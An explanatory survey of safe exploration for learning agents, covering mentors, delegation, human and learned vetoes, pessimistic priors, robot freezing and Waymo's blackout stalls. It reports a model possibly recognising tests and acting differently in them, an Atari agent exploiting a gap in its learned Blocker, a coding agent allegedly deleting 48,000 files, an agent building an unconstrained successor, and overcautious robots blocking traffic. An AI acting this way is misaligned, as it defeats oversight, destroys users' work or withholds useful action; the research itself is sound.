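Operators need to measure how often the agent acts when it should, as well as its score. For a coding agent, this could be the share of clear requests that lead to an edit. They should compare each version with a fixed early version as well as with the previous one, because declines too small to detect between consecutive versions can add up.

Real emergencies are too rare for such a count, so the plant's operators could hold drills by feeding the agent false pressure readings with the valve's motor disconnected. If the agent has stopped responding to one emergency in ten, 30 independent drills have a 96% chance of exposing at least one failure. The operators could add some drills to the training data to keep the agent from forgetting, but they would have to keep the others out, since the agent might otherwise learn to pass the drills without becoming safer.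 The Oxford article raises the further possibility that a model learns to recognise tests and behaves more cautiously in them than in ordinary use.

For agents whose weights keep changing, the article proposes detailed logs of what each update taught the model, limits on how far the model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and a new evaluation if it exceeds them. It acknowledges that none of this is fully developed. Whether the limits work depends largely on how operators measure drift. A change that affects only the plant agent's response to emergencies alters its behaviour in one hour out of 10,000, so an average over normal operation would hardly show it.

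Operators could instead check whether the parts of the network that produce a safety behaviour are still there. The Oxford article compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected to its wheels. Such checks could run after every batch of updates and might reveal damage before the behaviour changes, but current methods rely on the network staying the same. The warning signs from the previous section, such as a growing share of inactive units or a shrinking spread of rewards, are easier to measure. But they concern the network's general health, and an agent with a healthy network can still learn to leave the valve alone.

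If an agent learns by writing notes, operators can read them. An entry such as "closing the valve causes complaints" would be a useful warning. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* describes this as a safety benefit but also predicts that testing will become harder. Once an agent has built up months of memories, evaluators may be unable to recreate the conditions it works in. They could frequently test the deployed agent itself, though this might be too expensive.

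Monitoring works for gradual changes, but a sudden deletion leaves no time to react. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that the coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At that rate, a person who stopped it after five seconds would still lose more than 2,000 files. For actions like these, operators need to withhold permission or require approval in advance, and keep a backup that the agent cannot access.

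## Letting a mentor explore for the agent

Operators can forbid actions they know to be dangerous, but a learning agent also encounters actions whose effects nobody has listed. It can leave those to a mentor, which is a person or trusted policy that chooses actions for the agent or shows it what to do. The agent then acts on what it already knows, and the mentor explores while the agent watches.

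In Heaven or Hell, the agent needs to observe the mentor only once. It lets the mentor take the first step and copies that action, *a* or *b*, from then on. If the mentor knows which action is fatal, the agent's regret is zero in both environments, which no agent can achieve alone.

The mentor has to be safe but doesn't have to be good at the task, so Cohen and colleagues avoid the word "expert". They suggest a pilot for flying, a surgeon for surgery, or an existing program that people trust but would like to improve on. They compare the arrangement to parents letting a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck.

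### Delegating when an action might be a trap

In Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent chooses at each step whether to act itself or delegate to a mentor. If it delegates, the mentor acts, and the agent sees the action and its result.

The numbers of states, actions and hypotheses are all finite. Each hypothesis describes how the environment works *and* how the mentor behaves in it, and one of the hypotheses must be true. Kosoy makes two assumptions about the mentor:

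- The mentor never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run, and so never enters a trap.
- In every state, the mentor takes an optimal action with a probability greater than some number ε.

The agent divides its life into intervals and proceeds as follows.

1. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis, much as Thompson sampling does.
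2. Before taking an action, it checks what the remaining hypotheses predict about the mentor. If all of them give the mentor some chance of taking this action in this state, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates.
3. After every step, it updates the probabilities and discards any hypothesis that has fallen below a threshold η.

The second step keeps the agent out of traps. The mentor never enters one, so any action the mentor might take must be safe, and the agent doesn't need to know why.

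The third step allows the delegation to end. Without it, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could keep the agent from ever taking some action itself. But the agent may discard the true hypothesis. If there are N hypotheses, all equally likely at the start, the chance of this mistake is at most η(N − 1), which is 9% for ten hypotheses and a threshold η of 1%.

Take the version of Heaven or Hell with a third action that gives a reward of ½ and changes nothing. Suppose the mentor takes this action nine times out of ten and the good action otherwise. The agent draws the hypothesis that *a* is good. Under the other hypothesis the mentor would never take *a*, so the agent delegates. It keeps delegating until the mentor first takes *a* or *b*, which takes ten steps on average. That choice rules out one hypothesis. From the next interval at the latest, the agent gets a reward of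 1 per step, while the mentor averages 0.55.

### What Kosoy's bounds promise

The agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about the mentor, so it learns something by watching the mentor act. Kosoy proves that each delegation yields, on average, at least an amount of information roughly proportional to ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can't delegate forever. With ten hypotheses, η = 1% and ε = 10%, the proof shows that the agent delegates at most about 6,000 times on average, excluding cases where it discards the true hypothesis.

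For the main result, Kosoy lowers the threshold and lengthens the intervals as the agent becomes more patient. The total regret grows no faster than (1 − γ)^(−3/4), and the number of delegations very probably grows no faster than (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the agent looks 100 times further ahead, the bound on delegations becomes about 3 times as large and the bound on regret 32 times as large, so the bound on average loss per step falls by about two thirds. Regret here includes losses from the first step onward, so an agent that had fallen into a trap would fail this standard even though it would pass a test of asymptotic optimality.

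The bound is too loose to be of much use for a practical agent. It grows with N^1.5, so having ten times as many hypotheses makes it more than 30 times as large. With ten hypotheses, three actions and ε = 10%, the worst-case bound gives no guarantee unless the agent looks more than about 30 million steps ahead. This assumes that a constant Kosoy leaves unspecified equals 1. The designers also have to choose the threshold and the interval length for one particular discount factor.

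Plaut and colleagues object to the assumption that the number of states is finite. Under that assumption, an agent can eventually ask the mentor about every state, but a real agent never meets exactly the same situation twice. Their method relies on similarity between situations instead.

### Mentee asks when there is something to learn

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee for all computable environments, including those where no situation ever repeats. After every step, Mentee updates its beliefs about which environment it is in. It updates its beliefs about the mentor's policy only after steps on which the mentor acted.

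At each step, Mentee defers to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much Mentee expects to learn, and otherwise takes the Bayes-optimal action. The *information gain* from an experience measures how far it moves the agent's beliefs. It is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of each hypothesis's new probability to its old one. Finding out which of two equally likely hypotheses is true gives a gain of ln 2, or about 0.69. Mentee calculates the gain it expects by averaging over everything it thinks the mentor might do and the environment might return.

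Let V(m, k) be the gain that Mentee expected, k steps ago, from following the mentor for m steps. The probability of deferring is

β = Σₘ Σₖ [1/(m²(m + 1))] × min(1, (c/m) × V(m, k)),

where m runs over 1, 2, 3 and so on, k runs from 0 to m − 1 (or back to the agent's first step, if that is more recent), and c is a constant that sets how readily the agent asks. The fractions 1/(m²(m + 1)) add up to exactly 1 over all the terms, so β never exceeds 1. Half of this weight falls on single steps, a sixth on two-step stretches and a twelfth on three-step stretches.

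The formula includes past estimates because learning something can take several steps. If the mentor needs three steps to reach an unfamiliar room, Mentee learns little by following for only one. An estimate that three steps would be informative still counts for the next two steps, so Mentee has a real chance of following the mentor all the way to the room.

Suppose c = 1, Mentee could learn in one step everything the mentor has to teach, and it has expected a gain of 0.1 for some time. Mentee then defers on 6.4% of steps. If the expected gain falls to 0.01, it defers on 0.64%.

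The expected gain falls quickly with experience. Suppose a lever pays out with an unknown probability, and all probabilities are equally likely at first. The expected gain is about 0.19 for the first pull and about 0.005 for another pull after 100 pulls.

### Why Mentee stops asking and still catches up

The probability of deferring falls to zero because Mentee has only a finite amount to learn. Its initial beliefs must have finite *entropy*, which is the average amount of information needed to remove all its uncertainty. Suppose some term in the sum rose above a fixed positive number δ infinitely often. Each time, Mentee would have at least a δᵐ chance of following the mentor for the full m steps, and would gain at least a fixed amount of information on average by doing so. Over infinitely many occasions it would learn an infinite amount, which is impossible. For example, if the entropy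 is 5 and each occasion yields at least 0.1 on average, there can be at most 50 such occasions on average.

Requiring finite entropy excludes cases like the lever with a continuous range of possible payout probabilities, because the gains there shrink roughly like 1/(2n) and their sum grows without limit.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor:

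1. Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from following the mentor, it correctly predicts what would happen if it did. So it knows the value of the mentor's policy.
2. Like any Bayesian agent whose hypotheses include the truth, it also learns to predict the results of its own policy.
3. It chooses the policy with the highest value under its beliefs, so it expects to do at least as well as the mentor.
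4. Both predictions become accurate, so its actual value can't stay below the mentor's by any fixed amount.

The proof only works if Mentee doesn't become ever more farsighted, which a constant discount factor ensures. An agent that always deferred would also match its mentor, but it could never do better and would take up all the mentor's time.

The guarantee compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over in *Mentee's current situation*, so it can hold even if Mentee is in Hell. The same is true of asymptotic optimality, and Plaut and colleagues class the two together.

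### Mentee can still destroy itself

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee is not guaranteed to be safe overall. They say "at least its exploration is safe", but poor generalisation could lead it to destroy itself on a step when it isn't deferring to the mentor.

Suppose the can-collecting robot has watched its mentor drive through dozens of open doors and find cans behind them. It then comes to a lift whose doors are open onto an empty shaft. The mentor has always driven past it, but nothing the robot has observed contradicts the idea that there are cans behind every open door. If the robot gives that idea enough weight, driving into the shaft has the highest expected reward, so the robot drives in.

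Mentee can also knowingly take risks that the mentor never would. When it doesn't defer to the mentor, it follows the Bayes-optimal policy, which accepts some chance of Hell if the chance of Heaven is high enough.

Kosoy's agent avoids both mistakes because it takes an action only if the mentor might take it in the same state. Cohen and colleagues describe it as repeating only what it has seen the mentor do, which is slightly stricter than Kosoy's rule. They couldn't use this approach because the same state may never come up again in their setting.

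### A small early test on a grid

Cohen and colleagues tested a simplified Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which made the agent lose 30 points per step forever. Other cells contained walls or dispensers that gave 1 point with 75% probability. The nearest dispenser was at least five moves from the start. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

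Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points). It lost some time because the mentor sometimes led it away from a dispenser and it was slow to return.

This shows that the method can work on a small problem with an ideal mentor, but not how Mentee would do with a person who makes mistakes. Mentee's hypotheses also included the mentor's exact policy, because they covered every policy that picks at random from some set of directions in each cell. A person's policy is unlikely to be among them.

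The test also doesn't show how dangerous Mentee is when it isn't deferring. The agent started out believing that an unknown cell was as likely to hold a trap as a dispenser. The penalty for a trap was 40 times the average reward from a dispenser, so the agent had good reason to stay out of unknown cells. The danger would be greater if a trap looked like a good opportunity. The team didn't test a Bayes-optimal agent without a mentor, which would have shown how much of the safety came from the mentor and how much from the size of the penalty.

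### Deferring on a schedule

The Golden Handcuffs agent, Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 successor to Mentee, replaces the information gain with a simpler rule. At step t, it hands control to a randomly chosen mentor with probability t^(−1/3), for periods that slowly get longer. It also calls a mentor whenever it expects very low rewards. Its pessimistic prior makes this more likely in new situations.

Cohen and colleagues had proved only that Mentee matches one mentor in the limit. The new agent can have several mentors, and Ebtekar and Cohen prove that over T steps, the number of steps on which it falls noticeably short of the best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). They also address the gap in Mentee's safety. If an event has a simple enough description and has never happened before, the agent's own policy won't cause it until a mentor has.

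However, the mentors may have to work for a long time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent has a 1% chance of calling a mentor at step one million, and the mentor then stays for about 230 steps. Mentors are therefore in control about 70% of the time at step one million, and about 25% of the time at step one billion. With a discount factor of 0.9, the figures are about 19% and 3%.

### Giving the mentor a veto

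A mentor can also let the agent explore but block its dangerous actions. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a scheme of this kind that works with any agent. If the agent tries to step into a lava pit, the human stops the move, leaves the agent where it is and gives it a large penalty. The agent never learns that a human intervened. In a small environment, software can record each blocked action, and the human can stop watching after the agent has tried every catastrophic action once.

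The human doesn't need to know the exact value of each action. Suppose their estimates are never wrong by more than 5 points, and they block every action that looks more than 10 points worse than the best one. Then they never block the best action, and every action they allow is within 20 points of it. Abel and colleagues state this limit for the agent's whole future value, but their proof covers only a single action. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that loses 20 points at every step could lose 2,000 in total.

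*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested blocking on three Atari games. The researchers counted certain events as catastrophic, such as moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong. For the first 4.5 hours, one of them watched every frame and blocked catastrophic actions. They then trained a network, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions and take over.

With no oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant dying on the first level, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

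An early version of the Road Runner Blocker worked at first and then failed. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeated the first level, where it scored more than on the second. After 16 million frames it discovered it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it, and the Blocker failed to detect the danger there. The death rate rose until it was almost as high as without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the Blocker's training data, and the retrained version cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

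The Pong agent never stopped attempting catastrophes, even after it had mastered the game. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues switched off its learning, its random choices, or both.

| Catastrophes attempted per episode | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always takes the most likely action | 0.079 | 0 |

The attempts became rarer only when learning stopped, which suggests that the agent kept forgetting what was dangerous, like the DQN agent on the hill. Its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. So the agent always needs a Blocker, and would soon cause a catastrophe if released without one.

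Blocking also requires a lot of human labour, especially when the agent is already careful. In Pong, the human took 0.8 seconds per observation, and the Blocker needed about 120 examples of catastrophes. A new agent attempted one every 166 observations, so collecting the examples took about four hours. An agent that had already learned to avoid catastrophes would attempt one only every 100,000 observations, so collecting the same number would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many ledges to fall from, the estimate was at least a year.

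Some dangers leave no time for a veto. Abel and colleagues give the example of a car moving too fast to avoid an obstacle by braking at the last second.

Cohen and colleagues consider blocking the better method if the mentor can recognise every dangerous action, because it interferes least with an agent that is otherwise doing well. But a mentor may avoid a danger without being able to recognise it. For example, it might never occur to an experienced system administrator to run a dangerous sequence of ten commands, but if an agent proposed them one at a time, the administrator might approve them all. A mentor who chooses the actions instead of blocking them only has to know one safe thing to do.

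### Replacing most of the mentor's work with software

*Failure-Aware RL* (2026) develops the idea of a learned Blocker for robots. Its method predicts failures such as spilling water, and a recovery policy trained on existing data then steers the robot away from them. In training on real robots, this reduced failures that needed human help by 73.1% and raised performance by 11.3% on average.

In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) automate the help people give a robot that is making no progress. Their system estimates how close the robot is to finishing its task. If the estimate stops rising for a while, a second policy guides the robot towards a promising situation from an earlier attempt. They tested the system on a real robot arm with five tasks, including folding a towel and inserting a memory module.

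| Training method | Average success rate | Steps controlled by a human during training |
|---|---|---|
| Human help only | 81% | 34.3% |
| With *Failure-Aware RL* | 77% | 24.6% |
| With *UniIntervene* | 88% | 14.6% |

The human did less work on all five tasks with *UniIntervene*. The higher success rate is less certain, since each figure comes from 100 trials and a difference of seven points could be due to chance. The system detects lack of progress rather than danger, so it would not stop a robot that was making progress but heading into danger.

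Someone still has to train the software that takes over. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a recovery controller catches walking robots that are about to fall. The controller learned by falling in a simulator or a controlled rig, so the method moves the falls to a place where they do little harm. Unlike the Pong agent, two of the three robots eventually stopped needing the controller, while the third still used it on about 5% of steps. But on a simulated four-legged robot, 8.7% of recoveries failed, which means a 60% chance of at least one failure in ten recoveries.

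### When the mentor makes mistakes

Human mentors are less reliable than the theory assumes. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports an experiment in which eight people with experience controlling robots remotely watched a simulated robot learn and corrected it when they thought it necessary. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. A worse action isn't necessarily a dangerous one, so this doesn't refute the assumption that mentors avoid traps. Mentee would still match a clumsy mentor, and Kosoy's agent could surpass a mentor who occasionally acted optimally. But a Blocker trained on such corrections would learn many mistaken corrections.

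Fatal mistakes matter much more, even if very rare. If a mentor enters a trap on one delegated step in 10,000, there is a 45% chance of entering one within 6,000 delegations, the number that Kosoy's proof allowed in the example with ten hypotheses.

The Golden Handcuffs agent never stops calling its mentors, because the probabilities t^(−1/3) add up without limit. If every step a mentor takes carries the same small risk of destroying the agent, one of those steps eventually will. The agent is then in the same position as an asymptotically optimal one, except that the mentor makes the fatal move. Its designers could avoid this by ending the mentoring after a fixed number of steps, but no one would then correct the agent's remaining false beliefs.

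## Recognising when to ask for help or hold back

An agent with a mentor needs a rule for when to call, because calling at every step leaves the mentor doing all the work, while calling too rarely risks a fatal action that the mentor would have avoided. The Mentee agent calls when it expects to learn something. This rule doesn't help when the agent is wrongly confident, as the robot was when it expected cans at the bottom of the lift shaft.

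The agent could instead ask the mentor for help whenever a situation is unfamiliar. It could judge this by measuring how similar the situation is to others in which it has seen the mentor act. Or it could assume that anything without precedent might end in disaster, and ask for help if no available plan looks good enough under that assumption.

### When one mistake can end everything

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. At each step, the agent observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor for help. The payoff of an action is the probability that it causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The payoffs are multiplied rather than added, because the agent succeeds only if it avoids catastrophe at every step.

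Most learning theory requires only that an algorithm's *average* loss shrink to zero, which is far too lenient when mistakes can be catastrophic. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 mistakes in its first million steps, or one per 1,000 steps, and the rate may still be falling. If each mistake has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has only about a 0.004% chance of surviving them all. To be safe over long periods, the agent has to keep the *total* risk from its mistakes small.

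The agent never observes its payoffs. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend without crashing doesn't know whether the chance of a crash was 1% or 30%. So the agent can learn about danger only from what the mentor does.

### Local generalisation

Real situations rarely repeat exactly, so the agent has to apply the mentor's advice from one situation to similar ones. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume a limit on how much this can change the payoff, and call the assumption local generalisation. Suppose the agent is in situation x and saw the mentor act in an earlier situation x′. If the agent copies that action, its payoff differs from the payoff of the mentor's own choice in x by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant. If L is 0.5 and the distance is 0.02, copying adds at most one percentage point of risk.

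The distance is between descriptions of the two situations, each a list of n numbers. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, size alone would be a bad description, and a better one would put the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or the description, but it must be able to tell how far its current situation is from the nearest relevant one it has asked about.

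Murali and colleagues made a similar assumption about how abruptly terrain can become unsafe, but their rover had to be given the limit in advance. In both cases, the protection depends on what counts as similar. An open lift shaft may look like any other doorway to a camera pointing straight ahead. The can-collecting robot would then treat the shaft as familiar and drive in without asking for help.

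Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that an agent can't do this while rarely asking for help, even if the mentor follows a rule that would otherwise be easy to learn.

### Why asking too rarely can be fatal

Local generalisation isn't enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the share of steps an agent spends asking for help tends to zero as the number of steps T grows, then in the worst case its chance of avoiding catastrophe also tends to zero, even though the mentor is certain to avoid it.

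In the construction, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The range is divided into equal sections, and in each section one action is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous. The danger is greatest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges, so the safe action can differ from one section to the next without an abrupt change in risk. Advice about one section therefore doesn't help the agent identify the safe action in the others.

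Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. The wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the average is 1 in 40,000. But the agent can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000 and gets about half of them wrong, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000.

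An agent that asked once in every section would need 10,000 questions, or 1% of its steps, and would then be permanently safe. The theorem still holds because it uses a different worst case for each value of T, always with more sections than the agent's questions can cover. It therefore doesn't show that asking rarely is eventually fatal in a single fixed environment.

### When both the risk and the questions can vanish

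The agent can do much better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to some limited class. When there are two actions, one measure of how varied a class is is its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions.

The set of rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" has a VC dimension of 1. Some of these rules brake for a given obstacle and some don't, but no rule brakes for the farther of two obstacles and not for the nearer one. In the example with 10,000 sections, every combination of answers is possible, so the VC dimension is 10,000.

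Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that the agent's total extra risk and the share of steps on which it asks can both tend to zero if the VC dimension is finite and the situations aren't too concentrated. The second condition means that the probability of any group of situations is at most a fixed multiple of what it would be if all situations were equally likely.

If an adversary can choose the situations freely, the proof requires a stricter condition, a finite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the adversary can force even the best learner to make. The braking rules don't meet this condition, because the adversary can always pick a new distance that falls between the ones the learner already knows about.

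The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It queries the mentor at random times and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently, which limits the number of mistakes. It also queries the mentor whenever it is about to take an action that it hasn't observed the mentor take in any similar enough situation, which limits the danger of each mistake.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards

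An agent that only has to avoid catastrophe could often succeed by doing nothing. The model also evaluates the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so it does not account for opportunities that the agent's earlier actions have removed.

Plaut and colleagues remove both limitations in their 2025 paper on irreversible environments. The agent has to earn rewards, there may be infinitely many states, and there are no resets. The agent and the mentor start from the same state and then act separately. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret grows by 1 at every later step.

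The proof uses three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

1. **From constant feedback to occasional feedback.** Start with an algorithm that learns the right action after every step. Run it on T steps, but give it feedback on only about k of them, chosen at random. It then makes at most about T/k times as many mistakes as it would in k steps with constant feedback.
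2. **From occasional feedback to avoiding catastrophe.** Follow that algorithm in familiar situations, and ask the mentor if the nearest relevant situation is more than a distance ε away. Each mistake then adds at most Lε of risk, so the total extra risk is at most Lε times the number of mistakes.
3. **From avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards.** Keep the same algorithm. The agent's average loss of reward per step is at most about the same as the bound on its total extra risk.

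The last reduction works because the algorithm never uses the payoffs. Its guarantee therefore holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including ones that penalise the agent for entering states the mentor would rarely reach. The agent also cannot succeed just by standing still, because the guarantee covers environments where standing still is catastrophic.

For example, suppose one number describes each situation, L is 1, and the agent runs for 100 million steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, under the settings in the proof the agent asks for help at random on 1% of steps and makes about 100 mistakes. The distance ε is 0.0001, so each mistake adds at most 0.01% of risk, for a total of at most 1%. The average loss of reward per step is at most about 1%. Over a trillion steps, the share of steps with questions and the limits on total risk and average loss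 all fall to 0.1%.

The results are much worse when a situation takes more numbers to describe. If it takes n numbers, the bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks only as fast as T^(−1/(2n+2)).

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of steps with questions after 100 million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5% | 10¹² |
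| 10 | 43% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 91% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

The agent has to become familiar with the whole space, and the number of small regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, n. If each dimension is divided into ten, a ten-dimensional space has ten billion regions. These figures are upper bounds, so an agent might need less help in practice. Plaut and colleagues suggest that recordings of the mentor's earlier work could reduce the number of questions considerably.

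They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a lot of computation, and it assumes a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has. The agent is also only guaranteed to do about as well as its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can do better.

### Assuming the worst about anything new

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent that doesn't need a measure of distance. The agent collects the environments it currently considers most probable until their total probability exceeds a chosen level β, then picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across that set.

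Suppose that an agent can earn 0.6 per step by carrying on as usual, or try something new. It considers three environments:

| Environment | Probability | Value of the new plan |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.9 |
| B | 6% | 0.7 |
| C | 4% | 0 |

With β = 80%, the agent considers only A and tries the new plan. With β = 95%, it considers A and B and still tries it. With β = 97%, it considers all three and carries on as usual. A Bayes-optimal agent would try the new plan because the plan's expected value is about 0.85.

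The agent asks its mentor when it thinks the mentor might do much better than its own worst case, or when every policy has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking tends to zero. They also prove that, if β is high enough, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. This result covers any event that a program can recognise from the history within certain limits on time and memory, even one the designers haven't thought of.

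The proof uses an imaginary environment that matches the true one until the event happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. As with the dogmatic prior, nothing the agent observes before the event can provide evidence against this environment. The agent therefore keeps considering it, so the worst-case value of causing the event is zero.

The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If it initially gives the true environment a probability of 1%, and the imaginary one is a thousandth as likely, its pessimism level β must be 99.99999% to guarantee a 99% chance of respecting the precedent. Cohen and Hutter note that when Gaskett tested an even more extreme form of worst-case planning in 2003, it did more harm than good.

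### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen produce similar caution without a worst-case calculation. Their Golden Handcuffs agent maximises expected reward, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large, even though the real rewards all lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent has learned that familiar behaviour brings decent rewards, trying something new offers little gain and, under its beliefs, could bring a large loss.

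Suppose L is 999 and a familiar plan is worth 0.8. A new plan gives a reward of −999 at every step with probability *p*, and otherwise gives the full reward of 1. Its value is 1 − 1000*p*, so the agent rejects it if *p* is more than 0.02%. If the worst possible reward were 0, the agent would accept any risk up to 20%.

The agent hands control to a mentor whenever even its best plan has a value of −1 or less, which in this example means at least a 0.2% chance of permanent loss. Ebtekar and Cohen prove a limit on how many times this happens on average over the agent's entire life. If γ is 0.99 and the agent initially gives the true environment a probability of one in a thousand, the limit is about 690,000 steps.

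Under the safety theorem, only a mentor can be the first to cause a simple event, provided L is large enough for that event. An event is simple if a short program can recognise it from the history. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's theorem, this one allows no chance of failure, and the required L doesn't depend on how complicated the true environment is. But the required L doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event.

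A larger L weakens the performance guarantee, which limits the sum over T steps of the squared shortfall from the best mentor's value. The limit grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), but it also contains terms that grow at least as fast as L². With the numbers above and a single mentor, it falls below the worst possible total only after about 4 × 10²² steps. Each doubling of L multiplies that number of steps by about 64. The agent may do much better than the proof guarantees, but nobody has tested this.

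Nobody can run the exact agent either, because its prior covers all computable environments. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop. The safety theorem may not rule this out, because a program that recognises such a successor might be long.

### How much work is left for the mentor

Besides using the threshold, the Golden Handcuffs agent calls mentors on a schedule, which lets it discover good strategies that it would avoid on its own. The chance of starting a mentor's turn at step t falls as t^(−1/3), and the turn lasts for ln(t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps.

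With γ = 0.99, the mentor's share of the steps is about 70% at step one million and about 4% at step one trillion, when the agent acts for about 10,000 steps between mentor turns of about 460 steps. These figures exclude any calls to the mentor caused by the threshold.

At one step per second, the agent reaches step one million in 12 days and step one trillion in about 32,000 years. A human mentor would do most of the work for about the first nine months and would still be doing about a third of it after ten years. A trusted program could replace the mentor, but its designers would have to establish that it was safe.

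The turns are long because a strategy may produce its rewards only after many steps. With γ = 0.99, the rewards after the end of a turn still carry about 10% of the total weight at step one million, and about 1% at step one trillion. Shorter turns would take less of the mentor's time, but the agent might never see why the mentor's strategy was worth following.

### When caution becomes inability to act

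An agent that asks for help and promptly gets it has lost some independence, but the work still gets done. Caution becomes an inability to act when the agent neither takes an available action that is safe and useful nor gets anyone else to take it.

The Golden Handcuffs agent can't tell good novelty from bad. Suppose its mentors have never collected more than 1,000 cans in a day. A short program can recognise when the robot exceeds that daily total. If L is large enough, the robot has to hand over to a mentor as soon as it breaks the record, even though nothing bad has happened. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent may be unable to perform better than its mentors can. More adventurous mentors would help, if designers could show that those mentors were safe.

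This caution is partly a side effect of learning, because the agent becomes attached to familiar plans by learning that they pay well.

Robots that move through crowds have a related problem, which *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls the "freezing robot" problem. When the crowd becomes complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres to avoid collisions.

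The robot freezes because its planner treats people as obstacles that ignore it. Trautman and Krause found that uncertainty in predicting people's movements has little to do with the problem. Suppose five people walk towards a robot side by side, leaving gaps of half a metre, and the robot is 60 centimetres wide. Even with a perfect forecast of where they are heading, the planner would find no way through, though in reality someone would step aside. A later paper, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, argues that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates this kind of cooperation.

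Freezing in planners shows that more accurate predictions won't fix excessive caution if the agent is wrong about how others will respond to it. Freezing isn't necessarily a side effect of learning, though, because a planner can freeze without having learned anything.

Researchers are still working on the problem. *Look Further* (2026) attributes freezing to conservative policies and describes planners that make a robot move aside early to give pedestrians room. In *HiCrowd* (2026), the robot follows people who are already moving through the crowd. It froze less often than robots using the other methods in every test, including tests with recorded pedestrians who couldn't react to it, so a robot can sometimes avoid freezing even when nobody makes way for it. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report how dense the crowds were or include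 tests in denser ones, so it is unclear whether these robots would cope with denser crowds than they were designed for.

### When everyone asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that its choice is safe. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation that a backlog built up. Some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion.

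*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to fetch it. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and firefighters had to move another that was in their way at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of more than two and a half hours, most of it on hold. The city cautions that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

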